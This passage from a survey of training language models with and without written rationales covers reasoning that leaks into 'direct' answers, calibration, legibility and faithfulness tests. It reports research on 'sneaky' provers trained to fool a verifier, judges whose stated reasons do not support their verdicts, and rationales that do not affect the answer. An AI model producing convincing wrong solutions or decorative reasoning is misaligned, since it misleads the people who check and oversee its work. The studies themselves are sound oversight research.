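Training on the mixture raised direct-mode accuracy by 24 points, but the model's direct answers were seven times as long as those of the model trained only on direct examples, and two thirds as long as its own answers in explained mode. Much of the gain probably came from reasoning that had moved into the visible answer. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the model had to absorb the benefit of reasoning into its weights. A chat model's direct-mode accuracy therefore means little without the length of its answers.

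The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The paper attributes the 77.4% to a single mixture of 80,000 examples, but an appendix lists the same figures for two-phase training. Another model trained on a mixture of 80,000 examples scored 63.2% with 1,086 tokens.

Wang and colleagues also tested released Qwen3 models. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B wrote 646 reflection words in direct mode, over 99% fewer than the 83,703 it wrote in explained mode. But a language model judge found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of direct answers from three Qwen3 models. That range overstates how often the models failed to follow the switch, because any worked solution counts as reasoning. The paper's sample prompt also includes an instruction to reason step by step, which conflicts with the no-thinking signal.

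Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, ran a stricter test on six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They first turned thinking off, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, and asked for the final answer in a box. They then added an instruction to give the answer directly without any reasoning. They used GPT-5.5 to check whether the visible text contained at least one inference step, and its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. The table gives the percentage of answers with such a step.

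| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, with an instruction not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

The middle column is weak evidence of leakage because its prompt didn't rule out an explanation. The 62% in the last column is much stronger evidence. The instruction also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed.

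Lei and colleagues then forced four of the models to answer immediately by starting their response with "The answer is" and an open box. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. It also fell by nine points on yes-or-no questions, where the models had rarely reasoned, so some of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar format. Even allowing for that, about half of the models' direct-mode accuracy on mathematics seems to have depended on steps they wrote in the answer.

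The form of a question, as well as its difficulty, affects how often reasoning leaks into the answer. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers so that Qwen3-32B only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. The share of responses with visible reasoning fell from 87.0% to 36.9%. Leakage may therefore be a much smaller problem for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions than the mathematics results suggest.

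### Four ways to reduce the leak

Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data, the pairing of examples, the share of examples with rationales, and the order of training. The next table shows direct-mode results on MATH500 for different amounts and orders, using models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In two-phase training, the model trains on explained examples alone and then on the mixture, much as Qwen3 did.

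| Training examples | One mixture: accuracy | One mixture: tokens | Two phases: accuracy | Two phases: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.1 | 2,214 | 47.3 | 871 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 1,438 | 43.5 | 799 |
| 80,000 | 63.2 | 1,086 | 51.9 | 640 |
| 140,000 | 63.9 | 776 | 63.6 | 586 |

With a single mixture, more data made direct answers shorter without making them less accurate. But all of the data was mathematics, and the effect carried over poorly to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training on 140,000 examples, direct answers on GPQA still averaged 4,583 tokens, compared with 977 before any fine-tuning.

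Two-phase training shortened the answers at every scale, but with up to 80,000 examples it lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points. We would expect this if the training removed leaked reasoning that had been producing correct answers. The model kept its accuracy only at 140,000 examples.

Pairing means including both an explained and a direct answer to the same question in the training set. Wang and colleagues advise against it. With 40,000 examples, answers averaged 943 tokens without pairs and 1,438 with them, at almost the same accuracy. However, accuracy was six points lower without pairs at 20,000 examples and seven points lower at 80,000. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, pairing barely changed answer length on MATH500. An unpaired set of the same size also covers about twice as many questions, which could explain some of the benefit of avoiding pairs.

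For the rationale share, they kept the total at 80,000 examples and changed the proportions:

| Rationale share | Direct, MATH500: accuracy | Direct, MATH500: tokens | Explained, MATH500: accuracy | Explained, AIME24: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 62.5 | 1,121 | 86.6 | 31.3 |
| about 56% | 63.2 | 1,086 | 85.9 | 27.7 |
| 33% | 66.8 | 761 | 84.7 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 61.2 | 789 | 83.1 | 20.6 |

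Direct mode did best on MATH500 when one third of the training examples were explained. On the harder AIME24 problems, explained mode lost a third of its accuracy between the top and bottom rows, although Wang and colleagues describe it as largely unaffected by the share of explained examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.3% to 5.3%. Because the total number of examples was fixed, a lower share also meant fewer explained examples, so adding direct examples without removing explained ones might avoid this loss.

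### The combined recipe and an untested explanation

The final recipe uses two-phase training on 140,000 examples. Wang and colleagues advise against pairing two answers to the same question, but they did so here because using only one answer per question would have left too few examples. Compared with a single mixture of 80,000 examples, the recipe cut the mean length of direct answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. The additional data accounted for about 310 of the 500 tokens saved, and the second phase for about 190. Reflection words fell from 5,917 to 522, although the count was 1,535 in a second evaluation of the recipe.

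Results outside competition mathematics were worse. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, the recipe cut direct answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The longer direct answers had scored within four points of explained mode, so the leaked reasoning was evidently useful. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.0% with answers averaging 17 tokens. After the recipe, direct mode scored 56.5% with 736 tokens.

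The recipe's direct mode was also 12 points less accurate on MATH500 than the original model, which scored 75.4% with 641 tokens. The worked solutions in the direct examples may have caused part of this drop, since training on them alone gave only 53.1%. Developers could instead use direct answers written by the original model, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

They hypothesize that training in two phases helps by reducing interference between reasoning examples and direct ones. In a single mixture, the long reasoning examples would produce most of the changes to the weights, leaving the direct examples with little effect. If the model has already learned to reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to do so. They say they have not tested this hypothesis.

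The token counts make the hypothesis plausible. On MATH500, outputs averaged 4,341 tokens for the model trained only on reasoning and 430 for the one trained only on direct answers. If the training examples are about as long, direct answers would get about 9% of the weight in the loss in an even mixture. A simple test would be to average the loss separately for each kind of example, as Align does. Imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because increasing the data from 20,000 to 140,000 examples shortened direct answers without changing the proportions.

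### Different recipes and the dispute over pairs

*SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models for images and text whose reasoning versions went through training stages in the same order as Qwen3. The developers first trained them on 400,000 examples with long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Next, a fusion stage used 1 million examples drawn from both reasoning data and ordinary instructions, and more reinforcement learning followed. The model that wrote the first set of rationales had the correct answers, which can create the mismatch seen in dementia prediction. The developers discarded rationales that mostly repeated the answer, and reinforcement learning then trained SAIL-VL2 on reasoning it wrote without seeing the answer.

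The Korean company SK Telecom combined the modes differently in A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters. According to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), it fine-tuned two copies of one pre-trained model, one on reasoning examples and one on direct examples, and then averaged their weights:

θ = 0.8 × θ(reasoning) + 0.2 × θ(direct)

Merging models by averaging their weights avoids retraining for every mixture a developer wants to try, but it can fail badly. The SAIL-VL2 team found that merging two similarly trained models raised their average test score from about 75 to 77, while merging two trained with different settings or data lowered it to 13. SK Telecom's merged model worked reasonably well but sometimes mixed up the modes or left a reasoning block unclosed.

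To fix this, SK Telecom trained the merged model on paired answers, which Wang and colleagues advise against. A good argument for pairs is that when both modes share the same questions, only the control signal indicates which kind of answer to give. If all the explained examples are about mathematics and the direct ones are about other subjects, the model might learn to choose by topic. Wang and colleagues drew both kinds from mathematics, so their experiments do not test this.

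The A.X K1 report does not settle the dispute either. It cites Wang and colleagues but does not compare paired and unpaired versions or give the lengths of direct answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning penalised misused reasoning markers. As described, this penalty would not apply to reasoning in the visible answer if the markers were used correctly.

### Who chooses the mode

Users can turn thinking on or off in A.X K1, Qwen3, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) used similar switches in the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Lei and colleagues could set Gemini-3-Flash's thinking to minimal but could not turn it off completely. With closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5.4, users cannot tell from the setting whether one network produces both kinds of answer or the provider sends the requests to different networks.

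Some developers no longer have both modes share all of a model's weights. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has only one mode, although its predecessor had two. *Path-Lock Expert* keeps both modes in one model but gives each its own path through the network, and the control signal sets the path for the whole response.

The choice of mode can change a decision even when no calculation is involved. People usually take "some" to imply "not all", and "or" to imply "not both". *Entertain, then Cancel* tested 40 open models and found that thinking made 30 of them less likely to read at least one of these words that way. Turning thinking off to save time could therefore change how a model interprets a rule.

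## What explanations cost or add in accuracy

Writing out the steps helped GPT-J add large numbers, but writing a rationale made other models worse at predicting dementia. Each of those studies covered only a few tasks, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on 18 datasets. Four cover school mathematics, and the rest cover science exams, common sense, sentiment, topics, paraphrases, entailment, word senses and pronouns.

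For each dataset, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on 20,000 examples, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the answers, unlike in the dementia study, where the writer already knew the outcome. The researchers kept only the rationales that ended in the correct answer. At test time, they sampled ten outputs per question and took the most common answer. For the rationale-first model, this vote roughly averages over the rationales it might write, so one poor rationale could not decide the result.

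Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also raised it on two sets of science exam questions, but they lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, they lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. A search over learning rates and training lengths reduced the drop to 4.7 points. Rationales also lowered accuracy on some datasets when Zhu and colleagues tried other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, or had stronger models write the rationales.

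### Whether confidence matches accuracy

People who rely on a model's decisions also need to know how far to trust each one. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and adds up the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

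Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident about five of them and gets three right. It is 60% confident about the other five and also gets three right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first five and 0 for the other five, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of the ten sampled outputs that agreed on the answer. Training with rationales gave a lower calibration error than label-only training on 12 of the 18 datasets. The error fell most on the four mathematics sets and the harder science exam, and the next table shows the average error on these five datasets.

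| | Answers directly | Writes a rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Label-only training made the model badly overconfident on these datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happens because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. When the training examples include a long rationale, the model can also lower the loss by predicting the rationale better, so there is less pressure to push its confidence in the answer towards 100%.

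Much of the improvement in calibration is simply the improvement in accuracy, however. If a model is almost always sure of itself, its calibration error is roughly its confidence minus its accuracy, and every extra correct answer reduces it. On the mathematics set GSM8K, accuracy rose by 0.509 and the calibration error fell by 0.544. Across all 18 datasets, the two improvements had a correlation of 0.97 and followed this line:

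calibration gain = 0.75 × accuracy gain + 0.046

The 0.046 is the better estimate of how much rationales by themselves improve calibration. It is the drop in calibration error when accuracy stays the same. By the same line, calibration improves unless rationales lower accuracy by more than about six points.

### Which tasks gain from rationales

Zhu and colleagues argue that rationales help more on harder tasks. They tried three measures of difficulty. The accuracy of the label-only model predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.93. The length of the rationales that the untrained LLaMA-2 wrote for a dataset had a correlation of 0.71. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales had no correlation with the gain, which they suggest may be because GPT-3.5 had trained on similar questions.

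The line for label-only accuracy is:

accuracy gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

The paper prints the slope without a minus sign, but its plot and argument both require a negative slope. If label-only training reaches 60% on a task, the line predicts that rationales will add 19 points. The predicted gain falls to zero at about 84%, and above that rationales should lower accuracy.

This is a useful rule of thumb, but the correlation overstates how well it works. The gain is the rationale-first accuracy minus the label-only accuracy, so a low label-only score raises the gain by definition, even if the score is low by chance. Rationale length does not have this problem, and its correlation is weaker. Low accuracy can also have several causes. A task may need many steps, it may need facts the model lacks, or its labels may be ambiguous. Written steps clearly help only in the first case.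 In the dementia study, label-only training got about 85% of the cases right, and the line predicts a loss of one or two points at that accuracy, but the actual loss was almost nine.

### Is the text itself to blame?

To find out why rationales hurt accuracy on easier tasks, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless numbered placeholders, using 32 to 55 per example to match the average length of the rationales. They did this for QQP and two other datasets, one about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences and one about which person a sentence refers to. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of label-only training. They conclude that the meaning of the rationales lowers accuracy, not the format or the extra computation. On robots, too, meaningless dots had only a small effect.

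The control's placeholders always come in the same order, so the model soon predicts them perfectly and they stop adding to the loss, which avoids the imbalance that the Align loss corrects. They also contain no hint of the answer, so they cannot cause gradient starvation. The control therefore shows that the content of the text matters, but not whether it lowers accuracy during training or later, when the model writes a bad rationale and follows it.

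An analysis of errors supports the second possibility. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 questions that the label-only model got right and the rationale-first model got wrong. In 57 cases the rationale was illogical, and in 18 it was sensible but missed the point. For example, a news item said that Sun Microsystems, a computer company, had postponed a user conference. The model wrote that the item concerned a company's decisions and filed it under business instead of science and technology. In another 23 cases, the rationale only restated the question. When asked to classify a question about Willie Davis's baseball position, the model repeated that it was about his position and chose "entity" instead of "human being". The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases.

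A bad rationale before a wrong answer does not prove that the rationale caused the mistake, since a model that was already likely to give that answer may write reasons to match. Zhu and colleagues gave a model longer and longer portions of a rationale and sampled 100 answers at each length. The answer's probability fluctuated and then jumped once, near the words that introduced the conclusion, although they had expected a steady rise. At least in that example, the reasons before the conclusion did little to raise the answer's probability gradually.

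### Random words that improved ratings

An experiment at Amazon seems to contradict the finding that content matters. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. Three language models scored each conversation under four prompts and explained each score. The researchers used the average of the 12 scores as the label and had one of the three models merge the 12 explanations into one. They trained Mistral-7B on 10,000 conversations at a time, with and without the explanations, and included the explanations in the loss. Training with explanations lowered the test loss on the scores in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities.

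They then replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the squared error of the naturalness ratings after one pass through a mixed training set, averaged here over seven test sets.

| Text that accompanied the scores in training | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 |
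| The real explanations | 0.0124 |

Random words can't serve as reasoning, so any benefit must have come from their effect on the weights. Shah and colleagues think the words act as noise that keeps the model from memorising its training data. Consistent with this, the label-only models often got worse on test data after the first pass, while the models with explanations stayed stable.

The two studies nearly agree on the effect of text with no relevant content. Placeholders brought accuracy back to the label-only level, and dictionary words produced only a fifth of the gain from real explanations. The larger gains came from words that people would use to discuss conversations, and these words carry some meaning. If "robotic" and "repetitive" appear mostly beside low scores, the model can learn something from them about what a low score means.

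The two studies do conflict over genuine explanations, which helped in every one of Shah and colleagues' comparisons but hurt on 11 of Zhu and colleagues' datasets. The choice of model is unlikely to be the cause, because both teams used 7-billion-parameter models from the same year. The source of the labels is a more likely cause. Shah and colleagues trained their student to imitate the average judgement of three language models. The same models wrote the explanations, so the explanations described the judgement the student had to reproduce. In most of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, the labels existed independently of any explanation.

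The two studies also differ in their baselines and measures. Shah and colleagues compared their explanations with a label-only model that overfitted early, and a gentler training schedule might have helped that model as much as random words did. They measured squared error, which improves whenever a rating moves closer to the target, even if it still rounds to the same number, while Zhu and colleagues counted right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues' rationales improved calibration on more datasets than they improved accuracy, so both teams may have measured the same reduction in overfitting in different ways. However, in most of Shah and colleagues' comparisons, the final predictions were slightly more confident with explanations than without, which counts against this interpretation. Nobody has yet varied the labels, the baseline and the measure one at a time.

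### Rationales before a second stage of training

Training a model on rationales might prepare it for later training even if it doesn't improve accuracy at first. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) tested this in a competition to detect polarising posts on social media. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,222 English posts. In the rationale version, the model fills in a form before it gives the label. The form has fields for the group the post targets, the type of claim, six warning signs such as dehumanising language, and a short justification.

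The second stage, preference training, uses two outputs for the same post and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The researchers ranked correct outputs first, then false alarms, then missed cases, because a moderator can reverse a false alarm but may never see a missed post. The table shows macro F1 on 1,452 test posts.

| Fine-tuning | Before preference training | After preference training |
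|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.781 | 0.699 |
| With rationales | 0.771 | 0.789 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that rationales are valuable because they make preference training work. The collapse of the label-only model is weak evidence for this, because its preference training was designed for outputs with reasoning, a format it had never learned. Preference pairs made of bare labels would be a fairer test. Of the available numbers, the best results for each version give a fairer comparison. They are 0.789 and 0.781, a difference within the sampling error of about one point.

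They later repeated the fine-tuning with Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, and the rationale version was ahead from the start, at 0.810 against 0.802. They attribute this to scale, but the difference is equally small, and the training labels had also changed. Another model had reviewed written reasoning for each post and revised labels that the reasoning did not support, which may favour a model that learns from reasoning. Rationales made little difference to accuracy in this task, in either direction.

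### Losing the ability to explain

If people will read the rationales, their quality matters as well as their effect on the answers. A good explanation should convince a reader when the answer is right and make the mistake easy to find when it is wrong. Persuasiveness alone is not enough, because a fluent argument can also convince readers of a wrong answer. An explanation can meet both requirements without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

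Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *TLRD* that training a model only on labels can cause "explanation collapse", in which the model learns to give terse answers and no longer writes reliable explanations. They take the term from earlier work, and their main experiments do not measure how often the collapse happens. The warning is consistent with what happened to the Qwen3 models trained to code German tumour diagnoses, which stopped reasoning after training even with thinking switched on.

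Liang and colleagues wanted explanations for decisions about rows in a table, such as whether a loan applicant will default. A large model wrote the training rationales using each row, its correct label, statistics for the whole dataset, and up to 16 similar cases with known outcomes. The smaller student model had to learn to write both the rationale and the label from the row alone.

This made the explanations more specific. One explanation gave the share of applicants with a certain document flag set, 77.8% of those who defaulted and 70.4% of the others, which someone with the data can check. The student that generated it had no access to the data, so it had to reproduce such figures from training and could get them wrong. Predictions also improved over those of students trained on free-form explanations, with the F1 score for loan defaults rising from 19.9 to 25.1 for Llama 3.1-8B and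 from 20.0 to 25.7 for Gemma 3-12B.

Better explanations therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but this result compares two kinds of rationale. The main results include no language model fine-tuned on labels alone, so they do not show how explaining affects accuracy. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data that writes no explanations, still did better on loan defaults, with a score of 29.8. A developer who only wants to stop a model from losing the ability to explain can keep some explained examples in the training set, as any mixture of the two modes does.

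### What checkable solutions cost

Training a model for correct answers can also make the explanations it still writes harder to understand. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed this by training models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways within one text, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct did so reliably for solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones.

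As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. The solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a similar prover that is trying to fool it.

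Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. The training runs in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. Tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, reward it for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, reward it for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, restart both models from their original weights, and repeat.

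Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn to write helpful solutions in any style that the verifier happens to score highly. The method also depends on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but failed when it had a ten-thousandth or was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't follow the solutions at all, and that an equally large one makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict.

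Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used no human feedback. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. About 60% were correct, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

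Part of the tax probably arises because the same text has to both solve the problem and explain the solution to a reader. Solving a problem several ways helps the model catch its own mistakes, but it gives a reader with 45 seconds too much to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the reasoning from the proof. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, did so with a smaller model, Llama-2-7B. They first trained a solver only for correctness. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. In training, the translator lost reward if it wrote an especially convincing solution for a wrong answer.

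| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The last row exaggerates the benefit because that prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. They did not test the translations on people and report only that the solutions became shorter and more structured, so it is unclear whether human readers gain as much as they did in the earlier study.

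The translation doesn't lower accuracy because, like a label-first explanation, it comes after the model has decided and so doesn't affect the answer. A reader can use the translation to check whether the answer is right, but not to learn how the solver reached it.

Comparisons between finished models also hint at a tension between accuracy and clear reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks 12 reasoning models by how useful their written reasoning is to weaker models that continue it. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked 11th, while QwQ ranked highly with an accuracy of only 51%. These models differ in size, data and training, so the pattern does not show that making a model's reasoning clearer would make it less accurate. What helps a weaker model continue a text may also differ from what helps a person check it.

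A correct answer is weak evidence that the steps behind it are sound. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models that solve school mathematics problems often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, and do so more often on harder problems. STaR's filter checks only the answer, so it would keep such reasoning.

### Judges that must give good reasons

Researchers have tried directly rewarding judge models for the reasons they give. A judge model compares two responses to a request, writes its reasons and names the better response. Developers use its verdicts to train other models. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often reach the right verdict for poor reasons.

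In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but because it used emoji and was labelled "under 100 characters". The stronger model o3 counted the characters and identified the missing name. Both models chose correctly, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini gave none.

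To train better judges, Wang and colleagues split the human explanations in a large dataset into single points. A language model then matched these to the judge's own list of reasons, with each reason allowed to match only one point. The reward is a product:

reward = quality of the reasons × correctness of the verdict

The verdict counts as 1 or 0, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The quality score also depends on the order of the reasons. Each reason that matches a human point adds the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and the total is divided by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge gives three reasons, of which the first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the first and second match instead, it is (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.50. A judge therefore scores higher if it puts its most important reasons first.

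The researchers compared this with a reward for the verdict alone. On two test collections, average accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a judge with 14 billion parameters and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. The next table shows the effect on the reasons.

| | Before training | Rewarded for verdict only | Rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, general requests (%) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
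| Human reasons matched, creative writing (%) | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing (%) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.1 |

When the judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, they improved but its reasons got worse. Careful checking had little effect on the reward, so the judge stopped doing it. When it was rewarded only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them. A model trained on the better judge's verdicts scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for a model trained on the verdict-only judge's.

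The gain may come from the information in the human reasons rather than from explaining well. The reasons tell the judge which differences between the responses matter, and the verdict-only judge never received this information. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Judging the Justification* by scoring rationales without human explanations. Their method, DeCert, checks whether the responses support the rationale's claims, whether the rationale covers the important differences, and whether its claims justify the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the overall score is 0.43, compared with an average of 0.63, so a serious flaw in one respect is hard to offset with high scores in the others.

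DeCert then builds pairs for preference training, always ranking a correct verdict above a wrong one. When all sampled verdicts for a comparison are correct, it pairs the best rationale with the worst if they differ enough. Training on verdicts alone would have to discard these cases.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, DeCert raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses, from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B. It also reduced the share of reasons that did not follow from their premises, from 21.5% before training to 3.3% after. DeCert does use some additional information, because a language model lists the important differences between responses and notes which response each one favours. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs exist only because of the rationale scores, so part of the gain may come from having more training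 examples.

Both teams compared judges that write their reasons before the verdict. Their results show that better reasons can accompany better decisions in explained mode. They do not show that a judge with good reasons makes better decisions than one that answers directly, or that the reasons determine the verdict, as Sun and colleagues say of their own method.

### Which losses a developer can avoid

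The training setup causes many of the drops in accuracy or explanation quality. Training on label-only examples makes a model forget how to explain, and rewarding only the answer lets its explanations get worse. Developers can change both the examples and the reward without losing accuracy, and they can balance the loss as Align does.

Two losses are harder to avoid. The first affects decisions that a model can make in one step. For these decisions, a written rationale mostly adds chances to misread the input, as Shi and colleagues argued. Better training might reduce the number of bad rationales, but when Zhu and colleagues changed the model, the writer of the rationales and the training settings, rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks.

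The other loss arises on problems that do need several steps. The text that is best for finding an answer may include false starts, repetition and second attempts, while a reader needs one short argument, so a single text has to compromise. Using two texts avoids this, but it takes more computation, and the explanation plays no part in the decision. These drawbacks may be acceptable for school mathematics, where a reader can check each line of a proof on its own. They matter more for a judgement such as whether a post is polarising, because a reader cannot verify the answer in the same way and has more reason to ask what led the model to it.

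## Making the answer depend on the explanation

A reader who asks what led a model to its answer usually assumes that the written rationale did. In a model with both modes, there are two ways to get from the input to the answer:

- direct path: input → answer
- reasoned path: input → rationale → answer

In explained mode, the model can answer from its rationale or directly from the input, which is still in its context. The rationale-free examples in a mixture deliberately train the direct path. If that path already gives the right answer, the loss does not penalise the model for answering without using its rationale, and the rationale may then have no effect on the answer. The opposite problem is gradient starvation, where the rationale makes the answer so easy to predict that the direct path hardly trains.

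Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that a model's reasoning ends up having little effect on its answers mainly on tasks it can do without reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, once with written reasoning and once without. On tasks where the reasoning model's explanations ended up vague and hardly affected its answers, it was about 5 points less accurate than the model trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Because these were separate models, the experiment does not show that mixing the two kinds of training makes reasoning matter less, but mixing does teach one model to answer both with and without reasoning.

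### Changing the rationale to see whether the answer moves

If an answer depends on a rationale, changing the rationale should change the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did this by deletion. They cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, made the model answer at once, and compared p_k, the probability of its original answer at that point, with p_T, the probability after the full text:

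causal importance = (1/T) Σ_k distance(p_k, p_T)

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after its reasoning, and it is zero when they are equal. If an answer has a probability of 90% before any reasoning and 92% after all of it, the score is close to zero. After training, 18 of the 40 tasks had scores below 0.1, and 19 had lower scores than before training. On the tasks with scores near zero, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it wrote anything.

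In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead corrupted Gemma-2-9B's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer became wrong.

| Task set | Accuracy before any change (%) | Wrong after a corrupted step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
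| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on the explanation. Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in the mathematics and inserted false statements elsewhere. This difference does not explain the pattern, because false statements in the mathematics made only 6.5% of answers wrong. But the type of change does matter within a task. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, changed numbers made 64.5% of answers wrong, while false statements made no more than 24.2% wrong.

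If the answer stays right after a step in the explanation is corrupted, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to tell these cases apart, and the share of cases it classified as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

A rationale isn't necessarily a good explanation just because changing it changes the answer. For example, a rationale that only states "the answer is B" can completely control the answer without giving any reason for it.

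### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed their leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, to discount such rationales. For each item, their T5 observer makes three attempts to predict another model's answer: with the input and the rationale, with the input alone, and with the rationale alone. The effect of the rationale on item i is:

d_i = (1 if right with input and rationale, otherwise 0) − (1 if right with input alone, otherwise 0)

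If the observer succeeds with the rationale alone, the item counts as leaking. The score averages the effect within each group and gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (mean of d over leaking items) + ½ × (mean of d over non-leaking items)

Here is an invented example with four items:

| Item | Right with input and rationale | Right with input alone | Right with rationale alone | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
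| 1 | yes | no | yes (leaks) | +1 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes (leaks) | +1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes (leaks) | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | −1 |

The rationales raise the observer's accuracy from two items in four to three, a gain of 25 points, but LAS is negative. The mean effect is 0.67 for the items whose rationales leak the answer and −1 for the only item that does not leak, which the observer got right without the rationale and wrong with it. LAS is the average of the two, (0.67 − 1)/2, or −0.17.

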